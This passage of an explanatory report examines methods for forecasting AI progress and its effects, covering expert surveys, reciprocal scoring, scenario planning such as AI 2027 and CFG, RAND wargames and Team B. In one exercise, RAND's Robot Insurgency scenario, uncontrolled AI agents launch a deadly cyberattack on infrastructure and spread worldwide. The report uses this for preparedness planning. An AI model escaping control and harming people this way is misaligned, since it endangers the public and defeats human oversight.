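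That assumption changes the meaning of the date. If there is an 80 percent chance of AGI by 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only after 2050. The 40 percent figure is approximate because medians from different questions may not come from the same person.

The forecast also fits poorly with AI Impacts' date of 2042 for machines that outperform people at every task. That definition includes physical work, so it should usually be harder to meet. The researchers also answered more than a year earlier, when AI was less capable. The two groups may really disagree, or the difference may come from the wording or how each organisation combines answers.

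Forecasts of what a panel will later say can also be misread. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would say at the end of 2030 that each description fitted best. The average expert expected 23 percent to choose "rapid". The institute at first reported this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress, and AIgazine, a technology news site, repeated the claim. But someone certain that progress will be ambiguous, and that 23 percent of the panel will call it rapid, would give the same answer as someone who sees a 23 percent chance that the whole panel will. The institute corrected its report after readers objected and the blogger titotal published a full explanation.

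### Forecasts that events overtook

Some of the panel's forecasts already look too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 that asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026, but AI models soon exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations. Tournament participants made the same kind of error.

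In the spring 2026 survey, panellists forecast the longest task horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year at an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so later respondents had access to a result that earlier ones did not.

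These answers can be checked against each other before the year ends. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, and at that pace AI would reach eight-hour tasks in the autumn of 2027. But the direct forecasts of that date were later, at 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Some panellists may expect progress to slow sharply after 2026, and others may never have compared their two answers. The organisers could show panellists the implied date and ask whether they accept it.

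For the first time, the Forecasting Research Institute also repeated a question from the panel's first survey, about AI's overall effect on society. The main advantage of a panel is that repeated questions show who changed their forecast, and the panelists' written reasons may show why.

### Work, energy and economic growth

Forecasts about society need a statistic that someone will still be publishing at the deadline. For AI at work, the panel uses a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study that estimates the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. If that study ends, a panel appointed by the institute will choose a similar one, according to the market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*. The experts predicted 4 percent for 2025, 8 percent for 2027 and 18 percent for 2030. Traders on the page, a small play-money market, gave about even odds that the 2027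 figure would be below 10 percent, so they roughly agreed with the experts.

These percentages measure the share of work hours in which people use AI, not the share of work that AI replaces. AIgazine wrote that AI would "handle" 18 percent of work hours, but an hour counts as assisted even if AI saved the worker only a few minutes. If AI assists 18 percent of hours and saves a tenth of the time in each, it saves 1.8 percent of working time. And if workers misjudge how much time AI saves them, as the programmers in METR's trial did, a survey of workers won't measure the savings accurately.

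The panel's other forecasts need different evidence:

| Experts' forecast | 2030 | 2040 | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of US electricity | 7% | 12% | Power statistics, plus an estimate of how much data-centre use is for AI |
| Adults who use AI companions | 15% | 30% | A population survey that defines a companion |

These figures come from AIgazine, which misreported two of the panel's other results, so they warrant some caution. Electricity use should be the easier of the two to check because it is metered, but someone would still have to separate AI's share from other data centre uses, such as photo storage and film streaming.

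Growth and employment are harder. Governments publish figures for both, but a forecast of either one depends on how far AI advances and on what a given advance will do to the economy. Organisers can ask economists about these separately. For example, suppose an economist gives rapid AI progress a 20 percent chance, expects annual growth of 4 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it does not, and in both cases thinks the typical error is 1 percentage point. The total variance is then

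uncertainty within each case + uncertainty about which case occurs = 1² + 0.2 × 0.8 × (4 − 2)² = 1 + 0.64 = 1.64

Even if this economist knew exactly how fast AI would progress, 61 percent of their uncertainty about growth would remain. More research on how firms adopt technology might reduce that remainder, but better AI forecasts would not help much. The official growth figure will eventually show whether the overall forecast was close, but not how much of the growth AI caused, because nobody will observe the same economy without AI.

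Few forecasts about AI's effects on society can be checked against outcomes yet. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI in the 2025 AI Digest survey are among the exceptions, but these subjects are very different from employment or economic growth.

Until more results arrive, nobody can say whether the public, experts or the heads of the leading AI companies understand these effects best. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71 percent of the panel's forecasts, and expected AI to assist only 10 percent of work hours in 2030. The median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of AI experts, but only 17 percent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

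### Testing and weighting the experts

Elicitation methods from intelligence analysis could improve these surveys by testing how accurately the experts estimate. Organisers can include seed questions, which are questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn but the experts do not know. Experts on an AI survey panel might estimate a test score that a company will publish next week, or the latest official count of firms using AI. The organisers can then give more weight to people whose answers are accurate and whose stated uncertainty roughly matches the size of their errors.

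A short test can easily give good experts too little weight. Suppose experts give ranges that they think are 80 percent likely to contain the answer. A well-calibrated expert who answers ten questions will get six or fewer right about 12 percent of the time. An overconfident expert, whose ranges contain the answer only 60 percent of the time, will get eight or more right about 17 percent of the time. A panel that meets every month can ask enough questions to reduce this problem. Even then, the weights may not suit questions about AGI, because in the 2022 persuasion tournament, accuracy on questions that had resolved was almost unrelated to forecasts of long-run risk.

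*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey, conducted at three AI conferences in 2018, that used calibration questions. To avoid a single threshold for AGI, the survey asked what share of all paid human tasks machines could feasibly perform. The median answer was 21.5 percent at the time, 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. Respondents gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to automate 90 percent of tasks in 25 years and 99 percent in 50 years. They therefore expected the step from 90 to 99 percent to take about as long as reaching 90 percent, which may help explain why questions about automating every job produce such late dates.

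Respondents at the conference on human-level AI also gave earlier dates, and were less uncertain, than other respondents. Calibration questions can test whether this confidence is justified, at least on the subjects those questions cover. But the forecast of 40 percent for 2023 is still hard to score, because no agency measures the share of tasks that machines could perform, and the starting figure of 21.5 percent was itself an opinion.

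Delphi rounds would also let experts revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a Delphi exercise that two MIT research groups ran in three rounds in late 2025. The panel of 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. When asked to assume cost-effective safeguards, they still put five above 10 percent. They did not converge on which risks were most important. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was a top-three concern for only 26.8 percent of them.

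The rounds let the experts correct each other, but some problems remained. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that nearly 99 percent of the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and people who choose that work may be unusually worried. The study counted as a catastrophe either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 also depends on how the 18 risks are related. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, it would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. If they all came from the same cause, it could be as low as 10 percent. Asking the panel directly for the chance of any AI catastrophe would have shown which it had in mind.

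### Scoring forecasts when nobody knows the answer

Reciprocal scoring tries to reward careful work on questions whose answers will come too late or never. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups, ask each person to predict the median forecast of another group, and give larger rewards for closer predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the hope is that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the best guess at their answer is the most accurate answer.

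Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe this with a simple model. Let θ be the true value, f a person's forecast, and m the average of the others' forecasts. The person wants to keep the following as small as possible, apart from the cost of effort:

α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)²

Here α is how much the person cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize for agreeing with the others. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the person expects θ and m to be:

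f = [α × E(θ) + π × E(m)] / (α + π)

If someone has one unbiased piece of evidence pointing to 2045 and assumes that the others' evidence is equally good, both expectations are 2045. The best strategy is then to report 2045 honestly. A larger prize makes it worth working harder to find good evidence.

The argument fails if everyone's evidence is biased in the same direction. Suppose the whole group relies on a model that puts AGI ten years too early. Each person expects the others to use it too, so they all report the wrong date and earn excellent scores. Groups can also settle on a lazy answer. If everyone expects the others to spend a minute on a search engine, the best way to match them is to do the same. Karger and colleagues show that this strategy stops working when people win only if the whole group gives the same answer, and everyone knows that at least one member will do the work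 properly. This is a good reason to recruit people with strong records.

Secret information causes more trouble, because a person who knows something that the other group does not will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5 percent. But if a fact is known only inside one AI company, each outsider's chance of learning it might be 0.1 percent. The chance that all 50 miss it is then 95 percent, so an employee of that company would score better by leaving out the most useful evidence.

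The method has had one good test. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and asked them to forecast outcomes such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices a little under four weeks ahead. One group could win a prize for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third by random draw. The table gives the median error in standard deviations from the draw group's average, so lower is better.

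| Prize for | Central forecast | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

For central forecasts, trying to match the superforecasters worked as well as aiming for accuracy, but it worked slightly worse for the full range. However, the superforecasters could win money for being right about the real outcomes, rather than for predicting another group's guesses. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when no forecaster will ever be scored against the real outcome, as with a question about 2100.

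In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies. The teams converged, and the researchers think the teams' recommendations hold up in hindsight. However, no one can observe how many people would have died under policies the government did not choose.

Asking forecasters for the death toll "if the government requires masks" can mislead, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues instead told forecasters to assume that the policy began immediately and nothing else changed. The same wording would help in questions about AI accidents under a licensing law, since Congress is more likely to pass such a law after a serious accident.

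Reciprocal scoring cannot show which group is right when groups disagree, though. In the 2022 tournament, someone who correctly predicted both the experts' and the superforecasters' median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI would have earned perfect scores without knowing which group was closer to the truth.

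## Scenarios and policy exercises

When experts disagree this much, a government can prepare for several futures instead of deciding which group is right. Planners write scenarios for that purpose, and some also run exercises in which officials act as if one scenario had come true.

### How planners build scenarios

Planners first list drivers, which are developments that could shape the future. They rank the drivers by how much each matters to the decision and how uncertain it is. A driver that matters but is fairly predictable, such as the ageing of a country's population, goes into every scenario. Drivers that are both important and uncertain vary between scenarios. In the simplest version, planners combine two outcomes for each of the top two drivers, so fast or slow AI progress and an open or restricted chip trade would give four scenarios. Someone then writes each scenario as a story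 with dates and events, and the planners ask how a proposed policy would fare in it.

Morphological analysis extends this to more drivers. Planners list the possible states of each driver, form every combination and cross out those that make no sense. Norway has used the method in security planning, and the UK government used it for its 2030 AI scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used it between August 2024 and April 2025 to write scenarios about advanced AI, and published an account of each step.

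CFG started with 25 drivers and kept the nine that mattered most to large decisions and depended least on one another. It dropped job losses, for example, because these largely follow from how autonomous AI systems become. It turned each remaining driver into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For instance, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times faster.

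Nine yes-or-no questions have 2^9, or 512, combinations of answers. The staff shortened the list by looking for pairs and triplets of answers that did not fit together. For example, they ruled out the 128 combinations with an escalating race between the American and Chinese governments but no automated AI research, because they thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as urgent enough.

Another of CFG's rules seems to have removed a plausible future. Unless there was an international agreement, the rule excluded futures in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else while the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the leader is American, but both are met if a Chinese company has a year's lead.

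CFG cut some scenarios for reasons unrelated to likelihood. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did not consider these futures unlikely, but thought misuse mattered more to policymakers. The share of its scenarios that go badly therefore does not show how likely a bad outcome is.

The staff grouped what remained into ten storylines and drafted them year by year. Twenty experts then commented. The first draft of the arms race storyline ended in acute conflict, but after the comments CFG added a second ending, a long standoff between rival powers. CFG considered assigning probabilities to the scenarios but decided not to.

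The last step is to test policies. In one of CFG's scenarios, AI progress has slowed by 2027 and a company bets on an enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, and cheap, freely available models spread through the economy. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers soon use it without its safeguards. A health ministry that plans to rely on downloadable models would do well in the first ending. In the second, it would need stronger cyberdefences, which it might decide to buy anyway. The ministry can work this out without knowing which ending is likelier, but a plan that works in every written ending may still fail in a future the scenarios don't cover.

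### The Global Trends reports

The best-known American example is Global Trends, a series of public reports from the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the US intelligence agencies' joint assessments. The first, published in 1997, looked ahead to 2010. New editions followed every four or five years, each looking fifteen to twenty years ahead. Surf Wiki lists *Global Trends 2040*, from March 2021, as the most recent.

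The Washington Times (2012) reviewed the early editions and found large mistakes. The 1997 report did not predict the Asian financial crisis, which began later that year, or the global crisis of 2008. It predicted that Moscow's loss of authority over Russia would be hard to reverse, and that North Korea would be transformed within fifteen years, ending military tension on the peninsula. The next edition, from January 2001, predicted terrorist attacks on American facilities abroad but, according to the newspaper, did not mention al-Qaeda or an attack on American soil.

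Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has written about the series, told the newspaper that the reports tended to treat current conventional wisdom as a guide to the distant future. The 2001 edition, written after a long boom, predicted that the world economy would return to the growth rates of the 1960s and early 1970s. The CIA's 1983 panel had made the same complaint about failed estimates. The passages on Russia and North Korea also gave only one expected outcome each, which scenarios are supposed to prevent.

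Defenders of the series cite its successes. In *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, Paul Pillar credits earlier editions with identifying the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration. But a statement that a pandemic is possible would not be wrong even if none happened. Selected successes and failures can't show how accurate the series was. Measuring that would require grading every checkable claim and comparing the results with those of a simple forecasting rule, as Mandel and Barnes partly did for the Canadian analysts.

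The series stopped in 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports, and rejected its draft of the next edition. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* says the draft violated professional standards to promote a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities, but it quotes no passage as an example. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials instead attributed the rejection to the draft's warnings about climate change, which conflicted with the administration's support for fossil fuels. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever had a political agenda.

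The same reorganisation affects forecasting research. Gabbard told IARPA, which paid for the 2011–2015 tournament, to invest in solutions to near-term problems rather than long-term concepts that might never matter. The Center for Climate & Security (2026) quotes an article by people who had opposed the closure from the start. They warn that the loss of government capacity to analyse future trends, including AI, endangers national security. Still, a long-range office exists to study subjects like transformative AI, and a near-term research programme would probably not replace that office.

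### What scenarios do to judgment

Scenarios are meant to reduce experts' overconfidence by having them picture other outcomes. In Tetlock's study of political forecasts, as The Washington Times reports, experts who were 80 or 90 percent sure of a prediction were often right only 60 or 70 percent of the time. But Tetlock also found that when experts imagined many scenarios, the probabilities they gave could add up to more than 100 percent.

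Suppose an expert thinks a ruling party has a 40 percent chance of losing power within ten years and a 60 percent chance of keeping it. A planner then asks the expert to imagine four ways the party could fall. Each becomes easy to picture, and the expert gives 25 percent to an election defeat, 15 percent to a coup, 15 percent to a split in the party and 5 percent to an invasion. The expert's estimate that the party will lose power has now risen to 60 percent. If the expert still puts the chance of it keeping power at 60 percent, the total is 120 percent.

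Scaling the numbers back to a total of 100 percent removes the contradiction, and a similar adjustment improved the analysts' probabilities in the 2018 trial of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. But in this example, the chance of losing power would still be 50 percent, up from 40, even though the expert has learned nothing new about the country. Similarly, someone who reads several vivid accounts of an AI disaster may come to think one more likely simply because it is easier to imagine.

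The Good Judgment Project dropped its scenario training after the first year because probability training had worked better. This is evidence against using scenario training to improve short-range forecasts, but the project did not test whether the training helps people plan.

A single detailed scenario can mislead in another way. Each added detail makes a story easier to believe and less likely to come true exactly as written. If a scenario needs five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is

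0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

If a scenario has five steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole story has only a one in three chance. A reader who finds every step likely may not notice this. With ten such steps the chance is 11 percent. But other routes may lead to the same ending, so a sceptic who multiplies the steps of an AI scenario has shown only that the particular story is unlikely.

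### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the most widely discussed AI scenario, describes a single course of events in great detail. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors on Astral Codex Ten, coding agents in the scenario become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. China steals the best American model, and the two countries begin an arms race.

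The project grew out of a 2021 post in which Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the post was correct. Its errors included dating American limits on chip exports to China about two years too late and predicting a wave of AI propaganda that did not come. This record is impressive for a post written before ChatGPT existed, but the blogger who praised it had joined Kokotajlo's team. There is also a selection problem, because if many people write such posts, readers will remember the one that turned out well.

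Eli Lifland, another co-author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the most plausible story it could write at that level of detail. He accepts that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but thinks specific ones are worth working out even when they are improbable. The dates roughly followed Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team started writing, so Kokotajlo put about half his probability on later dates. Readers can easily forget this when events are described month by month.

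People can check AI 2027's detailed predictions, which is a clear advantage over Global Trends. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
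| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The team expressed the results as a pace, where 100 percent means events are moving as fast as in the scenario. As a rough example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025 and took about six months to reach $500 billion. The leading company in the scenario took about two, so OpenAI's valuation rose at about a third of the scenario's pace. Across all the quantitative measures, the team put the pace at roughly 65 percent. It judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

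That overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The team averaged within each category first so that these predictions would not dominate, because most of its uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The team's choice is sensible, but it would be more convincing if the team had made it before the results came in.

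The choice of baseline mattered even more for METR's task horizon. A graph published with the scenario contained an error. The horizon at 80 percent success was growing at 66 percent of the pace shown on that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace in a central forecast from the team's model.

The team then used the overall pace to adjust the scenario's dates. In *AI 2027*, the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence spans 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the pace of 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This calculation assumes that later events will be delayed by the same proportion as earlier ones, and a delay in companies' valuations is weak evidence for that.

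By November 2026 the same people had a very different view. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a new METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. From this they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which they put five months ahead of the scenario.

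The pace did not necessarily rise from 65 percent to more than 100, because the February figure averaged fifteen predictions about the industry, while the November figure concerns one quantity at one company. The November figure is also very uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration at either end of that range, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.2 to 2.5.

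The authors nevertheless changed their forecasts a great deal. They now all expect that 2027 will bring an AI system that a company would rather have than the best human researchers working without AI, provided nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such a system before 2029 at only 50 percent. That month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Since the forecasts changed this much in one report within three months, the earlier confidence was probably too high.

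Other evidence from November suggests slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the scenario predicts. He writes that the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than in *AI 2027*. His data and METR's estimate could both be accurate, because they cover different companies and measure different things. AI might also speed up research considerably by completing many short tasks. Naam notes that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot make the most useful comparison.

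In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the new forecasts, Zvi gives such an AI researcher slightly less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He warns against plans whose success depends on whether it arrives that soon. This is scenario planning advice, and it holds whether his probability or the forecasts' is more accurate.

Even if all of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 had been correct, that would have tested only the beginning of the scenario. Most people who follow AI, including many who doubt that superintelligence is near, expected better agents and higher revenue. The alarming steps come later, and critics dispute the timeline model behind them.

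### Several futures instead of one

CFG's *The future of AI*, published the same year, arranges five scenarios by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control it. Each scenario has two endings. CFG also chose how fast the largest training run would initially grow in each scenario.

| Scenario | Main development | Yearly growth in largest training run |
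|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrow uses | 2.5 times |
| Big AI | A few companies sell capable agents and control the market | 3 times |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | 3.25 times |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete through state-backed projects | 3.25 times |
| Take-off | Automated research leads to superintelligence | 3.5 times |

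Someone who reads all five scenarios is unlikely to mistake any one of them for a prediction, whereas readers of *AI 2027* can easily make that mistake. But the set can hardly be wrong. It has ten endings and no probabilities, so almost any future will look something like one of them, and a resemblance in 2030 will be poor evidence that the method worked.

The numbers allow some checks along the way. In CFG's gradual scenarios, scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, rise from 0.75 in 2024 by at most about 0.1 a year. In Take-off, they reach 1.21 by the end of 2025. The actual score was 1.13, according to Epoch AI. AI Digest's survey used a lower starting value than CFG, so the figures may not be fully comparable, but the result was much closer to Take-off. METR's estimate for Anthropic also fits badly with Plateau, in which progress has flattened by late 2026. An official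 could reasonably spend less time on Plateau now but still keep it, because the data from OpenAI and Google give it some support.

The two projects are less independent than they look. CFG excluded people with direct industry ties from its expert group but included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. CFG also used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper limit for most of its own. Where the projects agree, both may reflect the same group's judgment.

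### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has people act on a scenario, because a written one may go unread. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. According to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, without preparation, to deal with a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. An expert briefs them, and a facilitator playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. Note-takers record the questions participants argue about, the capabilities they wish they had and the plans they think someone should already have written.

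The short format lets RAND repeat each scenario with different people. Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in their first year. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports a total in the hundreds.

Smith and colleagues report on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In it, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading around the world.

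In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise to prevent a move against Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They saw no way to do both, but they found measures that would help in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over. They also realised they did not know which systems the government could shut down, if any.

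This is useful evidence of a gap in preparation. An official can follow it up by asking the responsible agencies whether they have such a list. The gap matters even if the scenario is unlikely, because a human attacker could exploit the same weakness. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that planning for the hardest cases often produces tools that help in easier ones.

The exercises are weaker evidence of what a real government would do. Of the 50 participants in the four runs, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations and 17 were current or former officials. Only one group consisted entirely of officials. Players also face no political consequences for their advice, and they can react only to the scenario RAND gives them. In the second turn, for instance, RAND presented a rogue AI that did not communicate, and the players asked for a better understanding of its psychology.

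*Infinite Potential*, a companion report by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), summarises six runs of a scenario about AGI. The players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims that it has passed the threshold for AGI and asks for government support.

The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, and that depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted the government to act aggressively, and so fast that it would have to bypass its usual procedures. The advice also depended on which risk worried players most. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American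 lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

Two officials who both believed an intelligence report that "China will reach AGI within 12 months" could still make opposite recommendations. The analysts would need to state when the system might arrive, what it could do, and how soon that would matter.

RAND did not assign the definitions, so it cannot tell whether they caused the difference. People who already favoured a hard line on China may have preferred a definition that made AGI sound decisive. Because the exercise takes only two hours, RAND could test this by randomly assigning groups different written definitions and amounts of warning, keeping everything else the same. If the advice varied in the same way, analysts would know that their wording can change policy advice. They could not use the experiment to judge whether China could reach AGI in 12 months, since every group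 would be told to assume that it might.

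## Red teams and structured disagreement

The players in RAND's exercise had to accept an intelligence report that China would reach AGI within 12 months. Before a real report like that goes to the president, someone should test whether the evidence supports it.

An organization can structure disagreement by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues an assigned case regardless of personal belief. For example, a manager might tell one analyst to argue that China is still ten years away from advanced AI. An organization can also set up a rival team, which analyses the same evidence separately and writes its own estimate. In an adversarial collaboration, people who really disagree settle on what evidence would change their minds and look for it together. Latham and Erez used this method when they disagreed about whether people commit more to goals they helped to set. They jointly designed four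 experiments, which explained why their earlier results had differed. Clark (2022), who promotes the method, cites studies in which scientists' existing beliefs affected how they judged their own and their peers' research.

A devil's advocate is the easiest of these to arrange, but experiments suggest that sincere dissent works better. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) compared people who really disagreed with a group and people who only played that part. The sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking, while the role-players tended to prompt new arguments for what the others already believed. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002), groups facing a business decision could ask for more information. Real disagreement reduced their bias towards information that supported their first choice more than a devil's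 advocate did. Neither experiment measured forecast accuracy, but both suggest that an agency should look for people who doubt an estimate, although it then has to decide which doubters to invite.

### Team B

The best-known rival team in US intelligence had this problem. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought the official estimates understated the threat from Soviet nuclear weapons. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board asked President Ford to authorise a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, persuaded the board to examine a current estimate first. His successor, George Bush, agreed to the analysis in 1976.

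There were three B Teams, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. All of them could use the agencies' data, and they had three formal meetings with the agencies' analysts after writing their first drafts. The Senate committee found the technical discussions the most rewarding, because both sides listened and the outsiders made useful contributions.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard specialist on Russia, led the best-remembered team, the one on Soviet objectives. Powerbase's *Team B* lists Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz among the participants. Members of the advisory board helped choose the teams. The Senate committee concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the result, because the members represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate eminent outsiders. Details then leaked to the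 press in a one-sided form.

The team concluded that the Soviet Union wanted strategic superiority and was building forces to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the agencies of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did. This criticism had some support. A review in the CIA's files, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, agreed that the agencies put too little effort into understanding the motives behind Soviet military policy. *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's history of its Soviet analysis, reports that analysts spent nearly all their effort estimating capabilities, while judgments about strategy often rested on unstated assumptions.

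Team B's picture of the Soviet Union has held up badly. Raymond Garthoff, a scholar quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, wrote after most of the records had become public that virtually all of the team's criticisms had proved wrong. Team B had claimed that a large and growing Soviet economy would pay for rapid military expansion. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, a critical account, both the economy and military production had begun to stagnate by the mid-1970s. The review in the CIA's files also found the team's report poorly documented, and called its claim that the agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic".

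Two senators defended the exercise in statements attached to the 1978 report. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that its purpose was to find out why past estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with them. In 1962, he wrote, a similar exercise would have picked people who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. Malcolm Wallop wrote that the agencies had wrongly predicted that the Soviet Union would not try to match the American number of missiles, and later that it would not go far beyond that number. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the team's report, argues that some of the failings the team identified still affect US assessments.

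Moynihan's argument justifies using such a panel to find weaknesses in an estimate, but not giving much weight to the panel's own conclusion. Suppose officials think an alarming claim has a 50 percent chance of being true. A panel chosen from people who already believe the claim might endorse it 95 percent of the time if it is true and 85 percent if it is false. Its endorsement should raise the officials' probability to only 53 percent (0.95 divided by 0.95 + 0.85). If a mixed panel would endorse the claim 80 percent of the time when it is true and 30 percent when it is false, its endorsement should raise the probability to 73 percent.

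The same reasoning applies to a panel on AI made up only of researchers who left their companies in alarm, or only of economists who expect little change. Either panel might find mistakes in an estimate, but officials could predict its conclusion before it met.

### Forecasters who disagreed about AI risk

Months of discussion in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament hardly changed anyone's mind about AI risk. To study why people disagree, the institute then brought together 22 people for the project described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The worried participants, all experts in the field, gave a 20 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the unworried ones, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one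 million for at least a million years.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) explores the limits of adversarial collaboration. Participants exchanged arguments and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. Neither side moved much towards the other.

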